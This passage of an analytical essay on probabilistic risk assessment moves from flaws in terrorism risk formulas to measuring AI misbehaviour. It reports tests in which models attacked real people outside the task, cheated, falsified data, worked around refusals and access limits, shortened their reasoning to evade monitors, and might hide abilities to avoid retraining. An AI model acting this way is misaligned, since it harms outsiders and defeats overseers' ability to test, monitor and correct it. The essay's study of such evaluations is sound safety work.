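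The total can also be too high. Suppose a town's water passes through two pumping stations in turn, so losing either one cuts off the supply. The cutoff costs $100 million whether one station is lost or both. Adding the consequences for the two stations gives $200 million for an attack that destroys both, which is twice the real loss.

Brown and Cox make this point about the electric grid, where the important question is whether an attack on a substation could cause a blackout like the one in the north-eastern United States in 2003. They call PRA, as currently practised, "completely inadequate" for such networks. However, an analyst can treat "both lines fail" as a scenario of its own, and the expected losses of separate scenarios add up. The practical difficulty is the number of combinations, since a network with 1,000 targets has 499,500 pairs and an attacker needs to find only one whose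 failure would cause serious damage.

### What do the numbers stand for?

The National Research Council found a clear case of ambiguous numbers in the department's infrastructure work. Experts scored the protection at each site, including its fences, gates and guards, and the department averaged the scores into a regional index. In an example with invented data for downtown Chicago, extra protection raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78. The presentation described this rise as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability".

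That percentage is just the rise in the index. The committee asked whether it meant 31% fewer casualties, a 31% lower expected loss, or something else. It also pointed out that if each figure could be wrong by 20%, the first might really be 63 and the second 55, which would turn the rise into a fall. The formula requires the probability that an attack succeeds, and a 31% rise in a score for fences and guards could accompany almost any change in that probability.

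According to the National Research Council, FEMA cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant programmes so that the rankings would depend less on assumptions about threats. This may have been sensible, but it shows that the programmes were not using the formula literally. Under the formula, halving the probability of attack, P(A), for every site would halve every risk and leave the ranking unchanged.

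Replacing the numbers with words creates further problems. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, repeats an example by Cox and two colleagues in which imaginary agents A and B have scores from 1 to 6 on three characteristics. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. A scores 3, 3 and 6, while B scores 4, 4 and 4. In words, A is medium, medium and high, and B is medium on all three, so A looks more dangerous. But multiplying the scores gives 54 for A and 64 for B. (Rozell gives 36 for A, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

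Brown and Cox complained that the department required applicants for grants to submit risk matrices, which are grids that sort threats into categories by likelihood and impact. Rozell warns that a matrix can be worse than random choice when the likeliest threats do the least harm. To see how, take a matrix that counts probabilities of 0.5 or more as high and losses of $50 million or more as high:

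| Threat | Probability | Loss ($ million) | Rating | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 45 | Low, low | 20.25 |
| Y | 0.75 | 15 | High, low | 11.25 |

The matrix ranks Y above X, although Y's expected loss is only a little more than half of X's. In both rows, the probability and the loss in hundreds of millions of dollars add up to 0.9. If every threat follows that pattern, those rated low on both scales have expected losses above $20 million, and the rest have expected losses of $20 million or less. The matrix then gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, whereas choosing at random would get about half of them right.

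Rozell recommends using a simple model with real numbers alongside expert judgement. His criticism of the categories strengthens the case for stating probabilities.

### Ranking targets and choosing defences

An official can't decide which defences to buy from risk estimates alone, even if the estimate for every target is accurate. In the next example, the government has $30 million to spend on three sites. Amounts are in millions of dollars, except in the last column.

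| Site | Expected loss now | Cost of defence | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Port | 60 | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| Station | 30 | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |

An official who starts with the riskiest site spends the whole budget on the airport and prevents $20 million in losses, which is less than the defence costs. The same money would pay for defences at both the port and the station and prevent $50 million in losses. The airport has the highest risk partly because it is hard to protect.

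*Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, uses the definition of risk from statistical decision theory, which assigns risk to actions instead of locations. The analyst calculates the average loss expected from each option, such as sending more soldiers or doing nothing. The review found that most of the mathematical literature covers only part of this calculation, typically the probability.

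Practitioners can add the missing step, a benefit-cost analysis. In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) proposed a framework that assesses consequence, vulnerability and threat, then ends with this analysis.

Ranking defences by the loss they prevent per dollar is better than ranking targets, but it can still lead to a poor choice when the budget is small. An official with only $20 million who followed the last column of the table would buy the station's defence first and then be unable to afford the port's. Buying only the port's defence would prevent $30 million in losses, compared with $20 million for the station's.

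Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, identified a more general problem. If the benefits of different defences are uncertain and correlated, working down a priority list fails to achieve the greatest reduction in risk. Suppose analysts expect one attack that would cost $100 million, with a 0.6 chance that it will come by road and a 0.4 chance by sea. Detectors A and B would each stop any attack by road, and detector C would stop any attack by sea. All three cost the same, and the government can afford two. A and B rank highest because each alone would reduce the expected loss by $60 million, compared with $40 million for C. But buying A and B together would still reduce it by only $60 million, while buying A and C would reduce it by the full $100 million.

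Defences A and B would each prevent an expected $60 million in losses on their own, and C would prevent $40 million. A priority list therefore ranks A and B first. But B stops only attacks that A would also stop, so A and B together still prevent only $60 million, while A and C together prevent $100 million.

Recalculating the list after each purchase would solve this example, since B would be worth nothing once the government had A. It would not solve the case of the two ferry terminals, where guarding both was worth the cost but guarding one was not. An official who considered one defence at a time, and bought it only if it was worth its cost, would guard neither terminal.

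Cox's remedy is portfolio optimisation, which compares combinations of defences. This needs more information than a list, because analysts have to estimate what each combination would achieve. Using probabilities doesn't cause the problem, which can also arise without an intelligent attacker. Two flood barriers on the same river can overlap just as the detectors do, and Cox made the same criticism of ranking systems for environmental risks.

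### An attacker who waits for a good day

In 1976 Norman Rasmussen warned that his reactor study, the Rasmussen Report, assumed failures were basically random. For deliberate human action, "such an assumption is surely not valid", he wrote in a passage the National Research Council quotes. Brown and Cox show how this problem affects P(S|A), the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, which is the factor that looks most like an engineering measurement.

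Their attacker watches his chance of success, which changes from day to day, and attacks only when it is at least p. A patient attacker sets p close to 1, while an impatient one sets it lower. If each day's chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and doesn't depend on the day before, it reaches p on a fraction 1 − p of days. He therefore waits 1 / (1 − p) days on average, counting the day of the attack. His chance of success when he attacks is between p and 1, and averages (1 + p) / 2.

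| Lowest chance he accepts (p) | Average wait (days) | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 95% |

The defences are identical in all three rows, but the vulnerability also depends on the attacker's rule, so an analyst can't find it by inspecting the defences alone. Past attacks are an unreliable guide to that rule, because impatient attackers attack more often and are overrepresented in the record. If one group uses p = 0.5 and another p = 0.9, then in 100 days the first makes about 50 attacks and the second about 10. The combined success rate is 78%, which understates the danger of an attack by the second group.

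A useful defence can even raise vulnerability. Suppose the attacker attacks whenever his chance of success is at least 0.5, and new defences make an attack impossible on every day when his chance would have been below 0.9. He now attacks only on the best days, a fifth as often as before, but his success rate rises from 75% to 95%. If a successful attack costs $100 million, the expected loss per day falls from 0.5 × 0.75 × 100 = $37.5 million to 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = $9.5 million. An official who looked only at vulnerability would think the defences had done harm.

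The product is correct both before and after the change, but the analyst must update P(A) and P(S|A) together, and the formula doesn't show how. The National Research Council made the same point when it wrote that feedbacks among the factors "cannot be represented so simply". To predict the new values, the analyst needs a model of the attacker's rule, with a probability distribution over p if she doesn't know how patient he is.

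Brown and Cox also suppose that the attacker knows the defender's estimate of vulnerability. He treats it as an upper limit on his actual chance of success and sets p, the lowest chance he will accept, at half of it. They conclude that her estimate will always be twice the value that triggers an attack. But his average chance of success when he attacks can be higher than p. With the daily chances used above, if she published an estimate of 2/3, he would set p at 1/3 and 2/3 of his attacks would succeed, so her estimate would be right. Their example works better if the attacker's chance rises slowly, because he then strikes as soon as it reaches p.

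They also claim that no similar limitation applies to natural hazards. In the National Research Council's account of flood risk, better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood does come. This is a partial counterexample, because here too a defence changes another factor in the formula, although the builders are not trying to defeat the defence.

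### Is a rough indicator good enough?

Ezell and colleagues made a modest claim for these calculations, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" in a passage that Brown and Cox quote. An official might use such an indicator to decide which sites to examine more closely, but not how much to spend on each.

For this purpose, the error from correlation between vulnerability and consequence may be tolerable. Vulnerability can't exceed 1, so the expected loss from an attack on a random day can't exceed the average consequence. Multiplying separate averages can therefore understate this loss by a factor of at most 1 divided by the average vulnerability. For the stadium this limit is 2, which is the error in the example. For a site with an average vulnerability of 0.1, the limit is 10. The National Research Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to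 10 or more is not unusual even in mature risk assessments.

The formula can overstate the loss without any such limit. If a depot is unguarded only when it is empty, the true expected loss is zero, however high the averages are. But an official who is only choosing sites to inspect would waste a visit finding this out.

Brown and Cox also attribute a stronger claim to Ezell and colleagues, that the formula is useful for setting priorities and allocating defensive resources. Their argument that one counterexample is enough doesn't refute this claim, because a method can be useful without always being right. Cox's finding that ranking systems generally give suboptimal advice doesn't show that the advice is bad, either. But Brown and Cox point out that nobody has shown the formula to give better results than random choice. Since the formula leaves out what each defence costs and how much risk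 it removes, its supporters need to show that it does better than random choice before officials use it to divide a budget.

*Danger Zone* defends the use of probabilities more generally. It argues that an attacker can deliberately do the unexpected only if he knows what the defenders expect, and that abandoning probabilities usually leads to a qualitative assessment, which is still a prior belief about the threat. The second point is persuasive, since an official who rates a threat "high" has judged its probability without giving a number. The first doesn't cover the example of the patient attacker, who needs to know only his own chance of success.

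## What can be measured about an AI model's choices?

The Department of Homeland Security had almost no way to check a probability for an attacker's choice, because nobody could make a terrorist group repeat the same decision a thousand times. An AI developer can give a model the same task thousands of times and count how often it does something harmful. The count gives the model's propensity, the rate at which it takes a given kind of action under stated conditions.

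The developer can also change one detail of the task and count again. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and testers can read it. Testers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, though this method is less developed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's most capable models, mentions activations only as a possible alternative to monitoring the written reasoning.

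### Restarting one decision

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no connection with the test it was taking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the model in a simulation from just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during a long task.

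Researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the underlying rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

They also questioned the models directly. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked simply whether the person was real. Still, a developer can't rely on asking a model to find out its propensity.

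### Rates and the conditions behind them

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge in the original test. In 10 of those attempts, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 involved Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
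| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also made it seem that the model could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, so the 8% overall rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

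AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, again without the filters. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so it could not harm anyone. GPT-6 Astra attempted the most serious unrequested action in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These unrounded figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which describes the attacks as completed, although AISI counted attempts.

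Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models, with slightly different figures for Astra and Sol. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models had stopped short in the other runs.

| Model | Attempted the most serious action | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
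| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the score is less reassuring for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met obstacles, the rate might rise when the obstacles are smaller or a more capable successor can overcome them.

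Small changes to the instructions had large effects. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave, Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious attempts fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In an earlier version of the whole test, described in OpenAI's system card, the behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 with clearer instructions. AISI then made the simulation more realistic. If both versions counted the same behaviour, the measured rate more than doubled from the earlier version to the later one, even though the test was still meant to measure the same thing.

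Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test. The next table compares Sol and Astra on AISI's test and on five others from OpenAI's system card. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran one of those five.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious unrequested action in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
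| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Falsifying data in Apollo's research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misconduct flags in simulated office work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did worse than Sol on the first test and better on the other five. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended. That is a fair summary of the last five tests, but it doesn't help someone who is about to use Astra in a situation like the one in the first. Several of the tests deliberately used situations likely to produce misconduct, so their misconduct rates are much higher than those in everyday work.

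Less serious misconduct is more common. According to The Decoder, AISI found that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, cheating in 67 of 475 runs.

Testers have to measure a model's chance of succeeding at an attempt separately from its propensity to make one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test in which AISI told models to take over a well-defended simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. In the formula for terrorism risk, these results are evidence about P(S|A), the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not about P(A), the chance of an attempt.

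### What a clean record is worth

A rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing 3,000 clean runs, and a smaller chance if the rate were higher.

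In Apollo's test of Astra, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm false data would do. The second result gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate of falsification under those instructions. By the same formula, the 44 clean runs by five other models in AISI's July test rule out only an average rate above about 7%. Similarly, twenty years without a terrorist attack would be consistent with an annual probability of up to about 14%, even if nothing relevant had changed in that time.

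The formula can give too low a bound if the runs are not independent. Suppose a model is run five times on each of 100 scenarios and never fails. Treating all 500 runs as independent gives a bound of 0.6%. But if the scenario alone determines what the model does, the four repeats of each scenario add no information and the bound is 3%. Runs can also affect one another. In the July incident, one model left accounts and other material online that later runs found and used.

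Testers also have to notice the failures. OpenAI gave Astra 54,218 tasks based on its employees' past work and used another model to monitor for misconduct. OpenAI found no action that seemed to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The bound is about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor would have caught every such action, and about 1 in 9,000 if it would have caught only half.

Low rates can still matter for a model in heavy use. Astra received 34 serious flags in the same simulation, or about 1 in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. To show that a rate is below 1 in a million, a developer would need 3 million clean runs. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the network test was $168, so 3 million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

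### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Developers therefore want to estimate rates lower than they can observe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with an unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the model's behaviour over many more queries.

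A tester can estimate a very small elicitation probability without waiting for a failure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a particular harmful response gives the probability of that response. This is harder for behaviour that can take many forms, because the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

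Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 100 queries, 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. A tester who ran each query once would probably not see the behaviour. But if the pattern continued, the worst of a million queries would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing it. The forecasts use extreme-value distributions, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record.

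The forecast is reliable only if the test queries resemble the ones the model will receive later. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or from a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. Testers can instead search for queries that cause failures. This may find failures that ordinary use would not reveal for years, but it doesn't show how often users will send such queries. Neither approach would help much with a model that misbehaves only in response to a future event, if nothing in the tests resembles that event.

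OpenAI tried to make its test of 54,218 tasks resemble real use. For each task, the company kept the earlier conversation and had the new model produce the next response, while another model simulated the tools it used. A judge model then compared the simulated response with the original and picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly realistic. However, the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warned that outside customers may use the model differently.

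### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better because it suspects that someone is testing it. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can make the propensity to misbehave lower in tests than in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it suspects half of the tests, the measured rate is 1%. If a later version suspects 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, although the model is no safer in use.

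A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of how often it suspects it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that signs of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. In Apollo's 2026 tests, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Because awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

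Clean runs are also less informative when a model suspects it is being tested. If a model suspected a test in half of 3,000 clean runs, and would have behaved well in those runs regardless, only the other 1,500 count. The upper bound on how often it misbehaves when it suspects nothing is then 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The same problem affects the improvement in Anthropic's models, from 60% for Mythos 5 to zero for Opus 5.5. The newer models suspected a test of alignment much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from this. The models' written reasoning doesn't show all of their suspicion either. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of that suspicion.

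Models can also behave *worse* when they think a situation is artificial, because an attack on a simulated person harms nobody. In 89% of Järviniemi and colleagues' runs, Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% might overstate what it would do in reality. But it sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. In July, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real people. A model's claim that a situation is simulated is therefore a poor reason to ignore its actions.

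Testers can reduce the problem with more realistic tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and four colleagues, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data, though a newer model might notice differences that those models missed. OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's advantage over Sol in the simulated office work. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that voiced suspicion doesn't explain the advantage, but the check couldn't rule out the effect of suspicions that didn't appear in the models' written reasoning.

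Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. According to OpenAI, Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and can do more difficult tasks without written reasoning. When told that a monitor would read its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, which occasionally let it avoid detection. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid reasoning inside ordinary text.

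### Text about misbehaving AI

Models learn partly from text that people have written about AI, so predictions of misbehaviour may help to cause it. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models more likely to choose misaligned actions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

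This is better evidence of cause and effect than any available about terrorists who might read a risk assessment, because the researchers controlled the models' training data. But the models were much smaller than the ones in the AISI tests, and the researchers measured the models' answers to questions about hypothetical situations. Answers to questions can differ from actions during a long task, as the restarted Mythos 5 showed.

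### How developers state the risk

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk from misalignment as "low". People can agree on a word like this while disagreeing about the probability it stands for, as they did with "serious possibility" in 1951. OpenAI's card for Astra gives many rates, but its overall judgement is only that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI also warns in its public summary that models of Astra's class could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitors of their reasoning. An official deciding whether to let the model into a hospital's computer system would still have to work out how likely serious harm is.

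Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a framework for this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), using methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors look for ways an AI system could cause harm, trace the steps from the system to each harm, and assign the harm to bands for likelihood and severity. They record their evidence and assumptions, then combine the results in a "risk report card". Bands with numerical limits are more precise than a word like "low", but a likelihood band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 still covers a tenfold difference in expected loss.

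Another option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. One step might be the claim that the model takes a certain harmful action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, supported by 3,000 runs in which it never took that action. Reviewers could challenge that step, for example by showing that the model had recognised many of the runs as tests.

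Measured propensities could supply some of the numbers for either format. Suppose tests suggest that a model attempts a harmful action in 1 in 10,000 tasks, and it will do a million tasks a month. That gives 100 attempts a month. If monitoring stops 95% of them, and each of the remaining 5 has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the expected number of serious incidents is 0.05 a month. Testers can measure how often the model attempts harm, and they can estimate how often monitoring stops it by telling a model to evade the monitor. The chance that an attempt causes serious harm is mostly a judgement. Multiplying the three rates also assumes that the model is no more likely to attempt harm when the monitor is weak.

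## Which of the arguments apply to a misaligned AI model?

The assumption that monitoring doesn't affect the rate of attempts is the kind that the National Research Council's committee criticised in the BTRA. But an AI model differs from a terrorist group in ways that strengthen some of the critics' arguments and weaken others.

AI risk researchers do not seem to have addressed the terrorism dispute. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations side by side as threat actors. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and draw inspiration from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. They criticise existing cybersecurity risk frameworks for not treating AI systems as attackers in their own right. The closest work is *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which cites Brown and Cox on the limits of conventional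 risk analysis and applies adversarial risk analysis to insiders. The conclusions about AI that follow are therefore inferences from the original arguments, not published findings.

### Being misaligned and acting on it

A developer can be unsure whether a model is misaligned, and also unsure what a misaligned model would do in a given situation. Once training ends, the model is a fixed set of numbers, and whether it is misaligned is a fact about those numbers. A 5% probability of misalignment is therefore a degree of belief, like the engineer's belief that her pump is faulty, and testing can change it. Adding a monitor can't change that probability, but it may change the probability that a misaligned model attempts harm.

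In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the conditions that must combine to cause it. For the AI to act unsafely, human attempts to make its goals safe must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it. The first two conditions determine whether the AI is misaligned, and the third separately determines whether it acts. Barrett and Baum left the probabilities blank because they thought many of them were too uncertain.

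It is easy to confuse how likely training is to produce a misaligned model with how often that model would do harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a standard engineering method with a failure called deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers. The paper rates the occurrence of this failure as "low but non-zero". That rating could describe how likely training is to produce such a model, although the phrase covers both 1 in 20 and 1 in a million. It can't also describe how often the model would then do harm, because that depends on the situations the model encounters.

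The committee's objection concerns only the probability of an attempt. A model doesn't choose whether to be misaligned, so analysts can't calculate that probability from its aims. They can still learn about it from tests, and the results apply to every copy of the model. A government studying terrorism lacks this advantage because evidence about one group may be of little use in assessing the next. But the advantage lasts only until the next update. Wisakanto and colleagues point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that fine-tuning and new releases can change the rules by which a model makes decisions.

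### Should the probability of an attempt be an output?

In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 95% chance that her model makes only ordinary errors. These cause 20 harmful actions per million tasks, whether or not anyone is watching. There is a 5% chance that the model is misaligned, in which case it attempts harm 10 times per million tasks under strong monitoring and 1,000 times under weak monitoring. The expected numbers of harmful actions per million tasks are:

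- Strong monitoring: 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 19.5
- Weak monitoring: 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69

If she uses the figure for strong monitoring to predict what happens under weak monitoring, her estimate is too low by a factor of 3.5. The committee's argument therefore applies whenever a model's behaviour depends on the defences it faces. This calculation is a simple form of adversarial risk analysis, which *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* lists as already used in cybersecurity.

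But the developer can try to measure the 10 and the 1,000 instead of inferring them from the model's goals, which helps Ezell and colleagues' defence of baseline probabilities. A panel of experts can't reassess its probabilities for all 1,024 combinations of ten optional defences, but a developer could use computers to run 3,000 tests on each, or about 3.1 million in all, though that would be expensive.

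The defence is therefore stronger for AI models than for terrorists, as long as models behave in tests as they do in use and the developer keeps repeating the tests. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed set of defences, although attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month. Workshop participants worried that the people who model and test AI risks lack the resources to keep up.

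### One hundred clean tests

A model can react to an assessment just by recognising that it is being tested, whereas the attackers Brown and Cox describe react by reading the assessment. According to *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025), a system that knows about the evaluation may hide its dangerous abilities so that its developers don't retrain or decommission it. The test record would then describe "evaluation conditions, not deployment", in the words of *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026).

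A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Before testing a model, a developer thinks there is a 5% probability that it has a kind of misalignment that makes it behave well when it recognises a test and misbehave whenever it doesn't. If the model doesn't have this misalignment, it never misbehaves. The developer runs 100 independent tests and sees no misbehaviour.

Let r be the probability that a misaligned model recognises any one test. It passes all 100 with probability r¹⁰⁰, so by Bayes' theorem:

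P(misaligned, given 100 clean tests) = 0.05 × r¹⁰⁰ / (0.05 × r¹⁰⁰ + 0.95)

| Share of tests recognised (r) | Chance that a misaligned model passes all 100 | Probability of misalignment afterwards | Clean tests needed to get below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 78 |
| 99% | 37% | 1.9% | 395 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 4.5% | 3,961 |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | No number is enough |

The developer has the same 100 clean tests in every row. They are strong evidence if the model recognises 95% of tests but almost no evidence if it recognises 99.9%, although most people would call both figures "nearly always".

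The recognition rate is the model's private information, like the attacker's research in Brown and Cox's example of two attack plans. The developer can average over the rates she considers possible, as the defender can in that example. If she thinks rates of 95% and 99.9% are equally likely, her probability of misalignment after the tests is about 2.3%. This is a legitimate degree of belief, but it depends almost entirely on how much weight she gives to the 99.9% rate.

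More tests may not help, because tests by the same team often share features. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all her tests share a feature by which a misaligned model always recognises them, and that otherwise the model has an independent 95% chance of recognising each one. After 100 clean tests, the probability of misalignment is about 0.55%, and more of these tests cannot bring it below 0.52%.

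The recognition rate would be hard to measure, because a model's written reasoning shows only some of its suspicions, as the tests of Mythos 5 found. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes such testing mathematically and uses a related quantity, how sensitive a test is to the danger it is meant to detect. It concludes that this sensitivity is hard to infer from real evaluations, even ones that publish the percentage of responses showing deception.

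A developer might try to avoid the problem by arguing that the model is unable to deceive its testers, whatever its aims. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) outlines such an argument, suggesting that a model lacks the ability to scheme (to pursue misaligned aims by deception) if it consistently fails more than half of a set of moderately difficult tests. But it notes that some of its example tests do not guard against a model failing on purpose, so the developer again needs to know whether the model recognised the tests. The argument also becomes harder to make as models improve.

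The assessment can depend on the model even more directly. Suitable experts are scarce, so some analysts have tried using language models to estimate the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, and that a more capable model's estimates might be strategically biased. If a developer took her estimates from the model she was assessing, she would be relying on a possible adversary to estimate its own risk, as if the Department of Homeland Security had asked a terrorist group to fill in the ranking.

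### What would one failure in 10,000 mean?

Suppose a regulator allows a model to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 tasks in deployment. For ordinary errors, a developer who sees no failures in 30,000 independent tests has a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. But if a misaligned model would recognise 99.9% of the tests, only about 30 of them show what it does when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in deployment is then about 1 in 10, and the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

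The target is also ambiguous. In the example of 100 clean tests, a misaligned model misbehaves in every task that it doesn't take for a test. If it recognizes 95% of tests, the developer should expect about 3 failures per 10,000 tasks after those 100 tests, and she would need 123 clean tests to meet the target. If it recognizes 99.9%, she should expect about 450 failures per 10,000 tasks and would need 6,263 clean tests.

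Even then, the model would fail in nearly every task or in none, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in nearly every task, so nobody would observe a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A regulator might accept one small failure in every 10,000 tasks but not a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model used in every hospital fails everywhere. Kaplan and Garrick criticised expected loss for hiding this kind of difference. The regulator could avoid this problem by setting separate limits for the probability of misalignment and the rate of ordinary errors, and by stating which defences both limits assume.

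A target also covers only the failures somebody has thought of. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), nobody can anticipate every path to an extreme AI risk. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can still help a developer decide which safeguard to improve first, but a regulator checking whether the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

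Likelihood bands like those of Wisakanto and colleagues don't show whether the model meets the target either. If each band covers a factor of ten, the example's range of 0.03% to 4.5% is more than two bands wide.

### When is a robust decision the better guide?

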